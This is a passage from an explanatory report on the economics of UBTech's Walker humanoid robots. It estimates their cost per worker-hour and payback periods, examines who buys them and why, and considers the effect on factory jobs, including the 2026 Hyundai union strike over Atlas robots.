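Neither price in the example is a confirmed list price. Of the 590 million yuan in revenue, 569 million came from what Gasgoo calls "custom solutions for other industries", which may include software and installation as well as robots. If so, 640,000 yuan overstates the price of the robot alone, though a factory might have to pay for the software and installation anyway.

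The lower price has weaker support. It comes from 中财网's *优必选Walker S3降价至18万 机器人量产拐点加速* (2026), an unsigned market brief dated 6 December, which says the S3 starts at 180,000 yuan, about 50 per cent less than the S2. That implies about 360,000 yuan for the S2, far below the revenue per robot. UBTech does not appear to have confirmed either price, and 快科技's launch report gave no price.

Lau's firm, Daiwa, reported on 1 December that the S3's overall cost was 20 to 30 per cent below the S2's. Excluding chips and memory, the reduction was more than 40 per cent. UBTech's managers expect to save another 10 to 15 per cent if they can switch to a Chinese-made domain controller, the robot's central computer, in 2027. A simpler design probably accounts for part of the saving, since 快科技 reports that the S3 has 66 per cent fewer wiring harnesses and half as many screws.

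UBTech could cut the price by 50 per cent while reducing costs by only 20 to 30 per cent if it accepted a thinner margin. If the S2 sold for 360,000 yuan at the company's overall gross margin of 44.7 per cent, it would have cost about 199,000 yuan to make, and the S3 would cost between 139,000 and 159,000. A price of 180,000 yuan would still leave a gross margin of 12 to 23 per cent. That price may be for a basic version, or may exclude installation.

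If UBTech instead cut the price only in proportion to the cost, the S3 would sell for 448,000 to 512,000 yuan, down from 640,000. A factory that pays 40 yuan an hour for labour would then need the robot to be 56 to 64 per cent as productive as a human worker to break even. That is above Tam's range for the S2 but well below UBTech's target for 2027.

*优必选揭晓超仿生机器人U1系列定价* (王, 2026) reports prices from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan for UBTech's U1 series of humanoids. The company can evidently price a humanoid below 180,000 yuan, but the U1 is a companion robot designed for conversation, so its price is a poor guide to the price of a machine that has to lift boxes all day.

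### Costs the example omits

Before the robot can start, somebody has to connect it to the factory's software, arrange the station and train the robot for the job. Xinhua reports that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards makes this integration more expensive. UBTech claims a 38 per cent improvement in "deployment efficiency" for the S3, which would shorten a ten-day installation to about a week.

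Somebody also has to deal with failures. The hypothetical robot in the earlier example needed seven minutes of a worker's time every hour, so one person could look after about eight such robots. A large fleet can share a worker this way, but a factory running only two robots at night still needs someone there. If that person has nothing else to do and the robots work at 40 per cent of human productivity, supervision alone adds 50 yuan to the cost of each worker-hour of output, which is more than it costs to employ a worker for an hour.

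The next table assumes a larger fleet, with one attendant for every eight robots and one spare for every ten. It also allows 100,000 yuan per robot for integration, spread over five years. These amounts are guesses too, and are again given in yuan per worker-hour at 6,000 hours a year.

| Cost | 640,000-yuan robot at 40% | 640,000-yuan robot at 80% | 180,000-yuan robot at 40% | 180,000-yuan robot at 80% |
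|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and upkeep | 80 | 40 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Attendant | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Integration | 8.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Spare robot | 8 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Total | 109 | 54 | 46 | 23 |

The extra costs double the cost of output from the cheaper robot. At 40 per cent of human productivity, this pushes it above the assumed 40 yuan for a worker. A lower purchase price does not reduce the attendant's wages or the installation bill. Higher productivity spreads both over more output, so UBTech's 80 per cent target still matters if the price falls to 180,000 yuan. The total for the more expensive robot may count some integration costs twice, because UBTech's revenue per robot may already include them.

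Upkeep of 10 per cent could also be too low. At one grasp a minute, a robot running for 6,000 hours a year would make 360,000 grasps, four and a half times the 80,000 that UBTech's hand has lasted in testing. If the hands lasted no longer in use, the factory would need four or five sets a year, and at the lower robot price it would have only 18,000 yuan to pay for them. The S3's batteries look less worrying, because 快科技 gives their life as 3,000 charging cycles. At eight hours per cycle, that is 24,000 hours, or four years in this example.

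The robot may lose its value before it wears out. UBTech began volume production of the S2 in November 2025 and launched its successor a year later. If a factory replaced the 640,000-yuan robot with a better model after three years rather than five, the basic cost at 40 per cent of human productivity would rise from 80 to 116 yuan per worker-hour, which gives some buyers a reason to wait.

A factory that needs a worker's full output within the day shift needs three robots at 40 per cent productivity, so it has to pay for a second station, and perhaps a third, each with its own racks and supply of parts. It also gives up the long hours that made the robots affordable. The 40 yuan for a worker also leaves out costs such as recruitment and training, but these are unlikely to offset the cost of a second station.

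### A slow arm that runs all night

Voigt and Haddadin argue that running robots around the clock makes economic sense, using the example of a robot arm that is slower than the Walker S2 is supposed to be. The arm took 15 seconds to test a hydraulic coupling that a worker could test in five. It took 5 minutes 50 seconds to assemble a control cabinet, compared with 1 minute 20 seconds by hand.

At 25 per cent of a worker's speed, one arm does six hours' worth of human work in 24 hours, or 75 per cent of an eight-hour shift. At 33 per cent, the top of the range in the study, it does as much in 24 hours as a worker does in a full shift.

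The researchers assume that the arm costs $60,000 and lasts for 20,000 hours, so each hour costs $3. At a quarter of human speed, the arm needs four hours, or $12, to match one hour of human work. That is less than the hourly wage of an assembly worker in all the high-wage economies they examined, and less than the minimum wage in Germany and Switzerland. China and Mexico only "approach the break-even point", so the arm still costs more than a worker there. A slow robot is therefore easier to justify in Germany than in China, where UBTech has most of its business.

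The $12 includes only the purchase price and assumes that the arm never waits for parts. Supervision might add little, because the arm completed 50 assemblies in a row without a failure in two of the three jobs, and in the third a single step failed once. But the researchers had fixed the parts in known positions, which removes much of the uncertainty that a Walker has to handle.

Voigt and Haddadin measure the arm's life in hours, whereas the Walker example uses years for the robot, which affects the case for working nights. If a robot becomes obsolete after five years regardless of use, every extra hour makes its output cheaper. If it wears out after 20,000 hours, working nights mostly means replacing it sooner. A Walker with that lifespan would last a little over three years at 6,000 hours a year. At 40 per cent of human productivity, its basic cost would rise from 80 to 107 yuan per worker-hour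 at the higher price, and from 22.5 to 30 yuan at the lower one.

### Aitu's 18-month payback

Manufacturers often judge a machine by its payback period, the time it takes for the savings to cover the purchase price. In years, this is

$$\frac{P}{H \times p \times w - m}$$

where $P$ is the price, $w$ is the hourly cost of a worker and $m$ is the yearly upkeep. With labour at 40 yuan an hour, a robot that runs for 6,000 hours at 40 per cent saves 96,000 yuan in wages every year. After upkeep, the 180,000-yuan robot pays for itself in 2.3 years and the 640,000-yuan one in 20, four times its assumed life. At 80 per cent, the periods fall to about one year and five years.

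Aitu, the maker of the fabric-loading humanoid, estimates that the robot will pay for itself in about 18 months "at the current level of efficiency", according to Xinhua. Two months earlier, its chief executive had put that efficiency at 20 to 30 per cent of a worker's. The published estimate does not include a price, a wage or the robot's running hours, so we can only work out what it implies.

If the robot ran for 6,000 hours a year and replaced labour at 40 yuan an hour, it would save 48,000 to 72,000 yuan a year. In 18 months that would cover a price of 72,000 to 108,000 yuan, with nothing left for upkeep. A single shift of 2,400 hours a year would cover only 29,000 to 43,000 yuan over the same period. Aitu's robot would have to be very cheap, unless the company is assuming higher wages or counting a benefit other than saved wages.

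A labour shortage could make a slower robot worth its cost. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that garment factories can't recruit enough people or persuade them to stay. If an automatic sewing machine would otherwise stand idle because no one is available to load it, a robot that loads it earns the factory the profit on the extra garments, which could be more than a worker's wage. Even a robot at 25 per cent of human productivity may then be a good purchase.

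The market brief from 中财网 cites research that calls 180,000 yuan a key psychological threshold for recovering the investment in an industrial robot. That threshold is reasonable for a factory that runs day and night. A robot at that price working only 2,400 hours a year at 40 per cent of human productivity would take almost nine years to pay for itself.

### Would a simpler machine do the job more cheaply?

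A factory choosing between a humanoid and a worker can also consider other machines. Ben Armstrong, executive director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times, according to Carscoops, that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". He argues that simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs for less money.

General Motors' product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are", and the company is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but do not walk. The G2, which has no legs, could already cut screw threads faster than a worker. Even a robot that has to move around may not need legs if the floor is flat, because it can use wheels, as Aitu's robot does.

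Humanoids still suit factories not designed for automation, as Lau points out, and they can move between production lines. The value of these advantages depends on how busy each station is.

Suppose a fixed arm with its conveyor and safety guards costs 200,000 yuan, works at a worker's speed, and has the same life and upkeep as the Walker in the example. The arm then costs 60,000 yuan a year, or 10 yuan per worker-hour of output if it runs for 6,000 hours. The 180,000-yuan humanoid costs more per worker-hour even at 80 per cent of human productivity. Rebuilding the station for the arm might cost another 300,000 yuan. Spread over five years, that would raise the arm's cost to 20 yuan per worker-hour, still below the humanoid's 22.5 yuan at 40 per cent productivity.

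The result changes if the job exists for only part of the year. At 1,500 hours a year, the arm's output costs 40 yuan per worker-hour even without rebuilding. The cheaper humanoid, at 40 per cent of human productivity, still costs 22.5 yuan if it spends the rest of its time on other jobs. With these invented prices, it costs less than the arm wherever a station has less than about 2,700 hours of work a year. The 640,000-yuan humanoid costs less than the arm only below 750 hours.

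This assumes that the humanoid can change jobs without delay and is equally productive at each of them. That favors the Walker S2, because a person has to change the robot's hands and it needs training for every new task. Lou told Xinhua that humanoids perform individual processes well but cannot yet run an entire production flow without people. He expects factories to test them in single processes from 2026 to 2028, and to begin using them across several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, most humanoids sold before then will stay at one station, where a fixed arm is usually cheaper if the work is steady.

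## Who buys the robots and why

UBTech sold 2,000 full-size humanoid robots in the eighteen months to June 2026. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a robot bought for 640,000 yuan costs more than a worker anywhere in Michael Tam's 30–50% productivity range, so many buyers probably had a reason other than saving wages. Tam said manufacturers were racing to order because they feared falling behind rivals that already had robots.

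### Fear of falling behind Tesla

Tam gave the Chinese carmaker BYD as an example. The Irish Times quotes him as saying that BYD might be "staying behind" if Tesla has "the advantage of deploying their own human robots" on its production lines.

A manufacturer could buy the robots without believing that today's models are any good. Ten robots at 640,000 yuan each cost 6.4 million yuan, which is a small sum for a large carmaker and gives its engineers some experience in case the technology improves quickly. Every other manufacturer can make the same calculation, so orders could multiply before any of the robots had proved useful.

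Tesla's advantage was hypothetical in January 2026, and there was still little sign of it late in the year. On 21 October, Tesla reported that it had begun building its Optimus humanoid on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called this an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

Tesla was building several hundred robots a week by September, although Lambert reports that suppliers could not keep up. At 300 a week, Tesla would need just over three weeks to build as many humanoids as UBTech sold in the first half of the year. But until Tesla fixes the hand and software problems described earlier, building more robots will not give it much advantage in making cars.

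BYD's plans are harder to establish, partly because it has denied a widely repeated report that about 150 BYD humanoids were already at work and that the company aimed to use 20,000 in its own operations by the end of 2026. 李 (2026) reported BYD's denial of both claims in *代号‘尧舜禹’”“年内自用2万台”等消息不实*, an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

However, Li Ke, an executive vice-president at BYD, said in an interview that the company is developing a humanoid, and suggested that it might one day sell home robots through its car dealers. BYD also owns about 2 per cent of the robot maker AgiBot and bought almost 8 per cent of PaXini, which makes touch-sensitive hands and humanoids. In September 2026 BYD and PaXini agreed to collaborate on data collection and robots for manufacturing, according to Gasgoo's *BYD Signs Partnership Agreement with PaXini to Advance Industrial Robot Applications*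 (2026).

The humanoid BYD has designed so far may not be for factories. The company said in July that it would unveil its first model in early August, according to Gasgoo's *BYD's Humanoid Robot to Debut in August* (2026). *BYD aussi a son propre robot humanoïde* (Olivier, 2026) describes a design that a patent made public in October. BYD intends that robot to present cars in showrooms, according to Autonews' *BYD запатентовал робота, который будет «продавать» автомобили*.

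*China's EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots* (Ren, 2026) partly supports Tam's account of demand. It describes BYD and its competitor Xpeng as speeding up plans to mass-produce humanoids, so Chinese carmakers do seem unwilling to leave the field to Tesla. But a carmaker that fears Tesla can build its own robots or invest in another manufacturer, and BYD is doing both. UBTech names BYD as a partner but does not appear to have said how many Walkers BYD has bought. Tam's account also deserves more caution than his admission about productivity, because UBTech benefits when manufacturers believe their rivals are ordering robots.

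### Orders, sales and capacity

UBTech and the press describe the size of its business with several figures that measure different things. An order is a commitment to buy. Capacity is the number of robots a factory could make in a year at full speed, and production is the number it does make. A robot may leave the factory months before it counts as sold. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that UBTech's rival Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, and that some customers had not yet formally accepted the robots they received.

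| Measure | Period | UBTech's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid orders | 2025 | Over 1.4 billion yuan |
| Full-size humanoids sold | 2025 | 1,079, for 820.6 million yuan |
| Full-size humanoids sold | First half of 2026 | 921, for 590.3 million yuan |
| Yearly capacity | End of 2025 | Over 6,000 |
| Yearly capacity of the Liuzhou factory | From September 2026 | 10,000 |
| Production target | 2026 | 10,000 |

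The sales figures cover more than the Walker S2. Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) defines "full-size" as taller than 160 centimetres, excluding toys and remote-controlled machines. UBTech told the Financial Times that it had met its target of delivering 500 factory humanoids in 2025, while its annual results put Walker S2 production and delivery at the "1,000-unit-level". UBTech therefore probably delivered between 500 and 1,079 Walker S2s that year.

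UBTech's growth rate for full-size humanoids looks flattering because the company sold almost none the year before. Shenzhen Daily reports that unit sales rose by 35,866 per cent in 2025, which implies that UBTech sold three in 2024. Revenue from the category in 2024 was 35.6 million yuan, or almost 12 million per robot, so it must have included much besides the robots.

UBTech's interim results report that unit sales in the first half of 2026 were up 1,946.7 per cent on a year earlier. This implies that it sold about 45 robots in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 1,034 for the second half. Compared with that second half, unit sales in early 2026 fell by 11 per cent and revenue by about a quarter. UBTech may deliver more robots towards the end of the year, and cheaper models may explain why revenue fell faster than unit sales. Even so, demand was not visibly accelerating in early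 2026.

Much of UBTech's humanoid revenue in the first half of 2026 may have come from orders placed in 2025. In November 2025 the company said it had received more than 800 million yuan in orders for Walker robots since the start of the year. By March 2026 it had told Science and Technology Daily that its humanoid orders for all of 2025 came to more than 1.4 billion yuan. That total exceeds its 2025 revenue from full-size humanoids by about 580 million yuan, which is close to the 590 million it earned in the next six months. The comparison is rough because the orders may include smaller humanoids and sales tax. Still, UBTech could have earned nearly all its humanoid revenue in the first half of 2026 without winning any new orders, and the business review in its interim results gives no value for new orders.

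Capacity has grown much faster than sales. In November 2025 UBTech planned to have the capacity to make 5,000 industrial humanoids a year by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027. It then moved the 10,000 target up to 2026. At its first-half rate, it would sell 1,842 full-size robots in a year, less than a third of the capacity it already had at the end of 2025.

The new factory in Liuzhou opened on 12 September 2026 and can make a robot every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that rate, a single eight-hour shift could make 10,000 robots in 208 working days, which is less than a year. If the factory had reached full speed at once and run one shift each weekday, it could have built about 3,600 by the end of December. Other plants would have to supply the remaining 6,400 for UBTech to meet its target of 10,000.

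UBTech would need to sell almost ten times as many full-size robots in the second half of 2026 as in the first to reach its target of 10,000 for the year. It has reported 13,361 orders for its U1 series of talking companion robots, which it describes as full-size, according to Gasgoo. If those robots count towards the target, UBTech could reach it without much more demand from factories.

### Factories, data centres and a border crossing

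UBTech's accounts do not show how many robots went to factories. In the first half of 2026, the company earned 21 million yuan from full-size humanoids in education and nothing from them in logistics. The other 569 million yuan, 96 per cent of its revenue from these robots, is reported under a category for all other sectors, which would include sales to car plants and probably to data-collection centres.

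UBTech's industrial partners include the carmakers BYD, Geely, Dongfeng Liuzhou, FAW-Volkswagen, Audi FAW and BAIC, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the delivery company SF Express. The company's descriptions of the work suggest that much of it is still at the trial stage. Zhou Jian, the chief executive, told Science and Technology Daily that UBTech had spent two years on proof-of-concept training in handling, sorting and inspection, starting with electric-car factories. In its interim results, UBTech describes "solution validation" for jobs such as moving materials, loading sheet metal and stacking goods on pallets. 廖 likewise places the robots on "trial production lines".

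UBTech completed deliveries to Foxconn, Honda, Jabil and the car-parts maker OPmobility in the first half of 2026. It lists these under logistics, the division that earned nothing from full-size humanoids such as the Walker, so the customers presumably bought other machines. That division's revenue from other robots rose by 153 per cent to 137 million yuan, so industrial companies are evidently willing to buy robots from UBTech.

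At UBTech's own factory in Liuzhou, wheeled Cruzr robots unload and stack pallets, feed machines and move materials, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026). Other robots and driverless vehicles help with final assembly. The account mentions Walkers only as products. Stacking was one of the two jobs Tam named for the Walker S2, so UBTech seems to have found wheels more practical on its own flat floor, although it may also use Walkers there.

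Data-collection centres produce recordings for training robots rather than stacked boxes. A robot that is only 30 per cent as productive as a worker can still serve them well if it moves reliably and records accurately.

Data-collection centres account for some of UBTech's largest orders. A contract to supply Walker S2s to one in Zigong, Sichuan province, was worth 159 million yuan, about a fifth of the orders announced by mid-November 2025. UBTech may run this centre itself, since Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"* reports that the company has built and operates data-collection centres in Sichuan and elsewhere. If so, the order is not an independent judgement of the robots' value.

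Later that month UBTech won a contract worth 264 million yuan for Walker S2s in Fangchenggang, a city on the border with Vietnam. The robots were meant to guide travellers, manage queues, patrol and help with logistics at border crossings. Most of these duties are closer to a receptionist's work than to factory work, and Tam's range does not measure how well a robot performs them. Together the Zigong and Fangchenggang contracts were worth 423 million yuan, or about 30 per cent of UBTech's humanoid orders for 2025.

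This supports the analyst Marco Wang's objection that most humanoids in China had gone to government-sponsored research centres and so prove little about commercial use. He also told the Financial Times that many deployments were only demonstrations or proofs of concept. Two large contracts can't show that his description fits most of UBTech's customers, and the company's November release didn't name the buyer of a 250-million-yuan order announced in September. But UBTech could easily answer Wang by publishing how many of its robots work in factories, which it does not appear to have done.

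### Airbus and Texas Instruments

Chinese industrial policy does not explain foreign manufacturers' interest in the robots. UBTech said in January 2026 that it had agreed to supply the Walker S2 to Airbus. MERICS describes this as an agreement to buy robots for aircraft assembly, but Airbus said the collaboration was at "a very early concept testing phase" and that it was also discussing possible work with other companies.

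The American chipmaker Texas Instruments reached an agreement with UBTech in 2025 and has bought Walker S2s for its semiconductor plants. It also supplies chips for UBTech's robots, so MERICS suggests the purchase may be reciprocal. A supplier might reasonably buy a few robots to support a growing customer or to see how its own components perform, even if the robots are less productive than human workers.

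By April 2026 UBTech was listing aircraft and semiconductor manufacturing among the industries where it had deployed robots, according to Shenzhen Daily. Airbus's description three months earlier sounded less advanced, and "deployed" can cover a single robot on trial. The business review in UBTech's August results names neither company and reports no outcome from either project.

UBTech's more recent foreign orders are for models other than the Walker S2. In September it announced over 50 million yuan of orders from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including for the U1 and the Walker C1, which greets and guides visitors, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Steps Up Overseas Push, Secures Over 50 Million Yuan* (2026). It had also signed a memorandum with the telecoms company Singtel. These deals are not evidence that factories outside China have moved beyond testing the Walker S2.

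### Support and warnings from the Chinese government

Chinese policymakers encourage companies to put humanoids in factories and hope industry will prove a convincing use for them. In 2026, the industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies have a deployment programme that requires measurable targets for humanoids in real workplaces, which partly addresses Wang's objection.

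It also gives state-owned companies a reason to take robots that don't yet pay for themselves. A manager may want to show progress to the commission that supervises the company, or may expect a failed trial to do less harm than refusing to take part. Dongfeng, FAW and BAIC are state-owned, and they or their joint ventures make up four of the eight industrial partners that UBTech named in November 2025. These carmakers may have good commercial reasons to test Walkers, but their orders are weaker evidence of this than an order from a private company under no political pressure.

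UBTech receives little in direct subsidies. Its "other income", mainly government grants and tax refunds, was 8.3 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or less than 1 per cent of revenue. The Zigong and Fangchenggang contracts together were worth about 50 times that other income. If public money paid for both, the state has supported UBTech far more as a customer than through grants. Other income also would not include cheap land, loans or help for private buyers.

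The government has also worried about supporting too many manufacturers. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. It counted more than 150 makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and said near-identical products could flood the market and crowd out research.

China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to an industry report, compared with an earlier estimate of about 14,400 for all of 2025. 廖 cautions that the two counts may use different methods, but the increase is so large that much of it is probably real.

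Profits remain rare among Chinese robot makers. Unitree earned 274 million yuan in the first half of 2026, while Dobot lost 108 million and Rokae 79 million, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026). UBTech lost 339 million, down from 440 million a year earlier according to its accounts, although Yicai Global says the loss widened. Losses are normal for a young industry that spends heavily on research. They become a problem if manufacturers build factories for demand that depends on public contracts, because a change in policy could leave much of the new capacity idle.

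### How far do orders show that the robots are useful?

An order shows that the buyer expects some benefit, but not necessarily from production-line work. A carmaker may want experience, a data centre wants recordings, and a city may want to attract robot companies. These can all be sensible purchases, but another factory can't use them to judge whether the Walker S2 can stack boxes cheaply enough to be worth buying.

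Sales are somewhat better evidence than orders because the customer has taken the robot, though the customer may not have paid yet. UBTech set aside 91 million yuan in the first half of 2026 to cover bills customers might not pay, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. The company attributes the increase mainly to a new way of estimating losses, and the figure covers all its products, so it is not a sign that Walker buyers are refusing to pay.

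The best commercial evidence would be a repeat order. A factory that has run ten Walkers for a year knows how often they fail, how much help they need and how much work they do. If it then buys another hundred at full price, without being subsidized or told to do so, it has probably found them useful. UBTech began delivering the Walker S2 in volume only in November 2025, so few factories could have run them for a year by the end of 2026.

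## What a half-speed robot means for factory workers

A robot that is 40 per cent as productive as a worker needs 20 hours to match an eight-hour shift, so it mainly threatens jobs where the work can wait, such as moving boxes. Jobs at stations that must keep up with a production line are much safer.

### Which work could the robot take over?

If nobody works the night shift, a robot that clears the day's leftover boxes overnight doesn't replace a night worker, but it leaves the day shift with less to do, and the factory may later hire fewer day workers. If a night worker already does the job and has to finish it within eight hours, the factory needs several robots to replace that person.

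A slow robot is easiest to justify in a vacant post, because even at 40 per cent of a worker's productivity it adds output where there was none.

Robots still deal poorly with the unexpected. Tan Dapeng, an engineering dean at Zhejiang University of Technology, told 钱江晚报 that humanoids must become better at working independently, staying stable and handling abnormal situations before they can really start work. If a nut is slightly off standard, he said, an experienced mechanic changes the angle by hand and tightens it, but a robot may not manage to line up the thread. When the paper's reporter visited Zeekr's factory in Ningbo, engineers had taken the humanoids back to the laboratory for adjustment, so a factory that relied on them would have needed people to cover.

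Robots can also take over a task without taking over anyone's whole job. Imagine five workers who each spend 60 per cent of a shift moving boxes and the rest clearing jams and fetching parts. Three robots at 40 per cent of human productivity, running 20 hours a day, could move all the boxes. That would replace three workers' worth of labour, but all five workers would still have jams to clear and parts to fetch. The factory could manage with two people only if they could handle all the jams and missing parts, including any that happened at the same time.

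The effect on workers' hours also depends on demand. The Korean researchers estimate that a worker who handed the soldering to a robot could make almost twice as many motors. That worker would keep a full-time job if the factory had enough orders for the extra motors, but otherwise the factory would need only about half the hours.

### How many workers could 10,000 robots replace?

UBTech's production target for 2026 is 10,000 robots. If all of them worked in factories for 20 hours a day at 40 per cent of human productivity, their daily output in worker-hours would be

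$$10{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.4 = 80{,}000$$

That is the output of 10,000 people on eight-hour shifts. The table shows how that number changes with the robots' productivity and hours.

| Productivity ratio | Workers matched, robots running 8 hours a day | Workers matched, robots running 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 20,000 |

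Chinese manufacturing employs roughly 100 million people, depending on how small workshops and the self-employed are counted. On any plausible figure, 10,000 workers are about one in 10,000 of the total. If factory careers last 40 years, about 2.5 million people retire from Chinese manufacturing every year, so the robots would do the work of about as many people as retire in a day and a half.

Manufacturers would need a million robots working at 40 per cent of human productivity, or half a million at 80 per cent, to do the work of 1 per cent of China's factory workers. UBTech's Liuzhou factory would take 100 years to build a million robots at its stated capacity.

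The effect on a single employer could be much larger. A hundred such robots in a factory with 500 workers could do a fifth of the work, if much of it suited them. Joyson Electronics, a car-parts maker in Ningbo, has said that several thousand workstations in its factories worldwide could suit robots, according to 钱江晚报.

National employment statistics are unlikely to detect a change of one worker in 10,000. The Walker S2 has also been in use too briefly to provide much evidence. The best-known measurements concern older industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points.

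That result shows that robots can reduce employment, but it is a poor guide to the effect of humanoids. A typical industrial arm keeps pace with its line, so it probably replaces more labour per hour than a Walker S2, but a humanoid might eventually do jobs that no arm could.

### Labour shortages and new jobs

Robot makers say their robots are filling jobs that people don't want. Lou Lingtong of the garment-robot maker Aitu told Xinhua in July 2026 that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. His claim is plausible because there are so few robots. But Aitu benefits if people believe there is a labor shortage, so vacancy figures from garment companies would be better evidence.

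Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, told 钱江晚报 that fewer young people are willing to work in factories, and that the first question many garment bosses ask him is which automation can replace manual labour. They may ask because they can't find workers or because they want to employ fewer. Zhang expects people and humanoids to work side by side for a long time, and thinks full replacement in garment making is at least ten years away.

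Even a robot that fills a vacant job can affect workers. An employer who can't recruit usually has to offer better pay or conditions, and a robot reduces that pressure.

Wider use of humanoids would also create jobs in maintenance, debugging and further development, Xiong Rong, chief scientist at the Zhejiang Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told Xinhua. She did not estimate how many. With one attendant for every eight robots, as the earlier cost example assumed, 10,000 robots running 20 hours a day would need 3,125 attendants on eight-hour shifts. That is a little under a third of the 10,000 workers whose output the robots match. Technicians and programmers would add to that number, but fewer attendants would be needed as the robots failed less often. Workers who used to stack boxes might also need retraining to repair robots.

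### The dispute at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor's South Korean union has spent much of 2026 in a dispute partly about humanoids. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Atlas humanoid. In early January the group unveiled the production version of Atlas and said it would use the robot at its US plant in Georgia from 2028. It hoped to use Atlas at all its production sites, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

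On 22 January, Hyundai Motor's union warned that "not a single robot" could enter the workplace without its agreement. It expected "employment shocks" and also objected to Hyundai moving production to Georgia, which it saw as another threat to jobs. Hyundai replied that robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

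Annual wage talks opened in May. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" as well as higher pay, and that more than 86 per cent of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike on 24 June. Partial strikes began on 13 July, with workers on both shifts leaving two hours early.

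Accounts differ on how much the strike was about robots. BHRRC's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) presents opposition to Atlas as the cause. According to Darth Sahara's *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026), Hyundai denied this and said the talks did not cover any use of robots in South Korea.

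The denial goes too far, because the union had made a formal demand about AI and one of its negotiators told the Wall Street Journal that the robot plan was a sticking point. But bonuses were also a major issue, and Hyundai had not yet scheduled any Atlas robots for South Korea. Pearl (2026) argues in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots* that the union wanted good terms before the robots arrived, not a permanent ban. It sought a fixed salary, which would protect pay if automation cut working hours. Pearl suggests that a later retirement age would also make it harder for Hyundai to shrink its workforce by not replacing retirees.

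On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. The two sides reached a tentative agreement four days later, and on 31 August members approved it with 61.55 per cent of the vote, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). Lost production was about 55,200 vehicles, according to industry estimates.

| What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| No robots without its agreement | Information about new technology and a joint response to it, but no reported veto |
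| Guaranteed employment as AI arrives | 500 new technical workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| 149,600 won more base pay a month | 100,000 won more |
| Retirement at 65 | A rise from 60 to 65 if the law changes |

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, explains that Hyundai's new posts were meant to ease fears of job losses. The posts equal only 1.3 per cent of the union's membership. *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leadership, notes that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in the past decade. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, report a more favourable interpretation, that the two sides traded the pace of automation against job security. That security looks weak, because the reported terms do not stop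 Hyundai from employing fewer people after 2028.

Hyundai has continued with its plans. In September it opened a centre in Georgia to train Atlas for factory work, and it intends to use about 25,000 of the robots on Hyundai and Kia lines worldwide over the next few years, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). If Atlas worked 20 hours a day at 40 per cent of human productivity, 25,000 robots would do as much work as 25,000 people on eight-hour shifts. That is almost two-thirds of the Korean union's membership, although Hyundai would spread the robots over several countries.

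### American car workers

The United Auto Workers (UAW), the main American car workers' union, also expects AI robots to threaten jobs and wants a share of the gains, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026).

James Cotton, president of a union local, objected when General Motors installed 50 robots at a Detroit plant where it had laid off more than 1,000 people. "Our manpower is being taken away from us," he said (McGiff, 2026, *Outrage as GM sidelines 1,000 workers at Detroit flagship plant*). GM said the layoffs were temporary and that the robots improved safety and made the work less physically demanding.

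These are collaborative robots rather than humanoids, and they work beside people. They can't explain most of the layoffs. Fifty robots working at full human speed around the clock would match 150 workers on eight-hour shifts. GM was also cutting costs because demand for its electric vehicles had weakened. Cotton may still be right to fear that some jobs won't come back when demand recovers.

### Should workers find 30 to 50 per cent reassuring?

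Tam's figure means that a person still produces two to three times as much as a Walker S2 in the same hours. That gives workers good protection against replacement on a paced line or in a factory that runs one shift. It also helps protect them where wages are low, because a robot saves the factory less money there.

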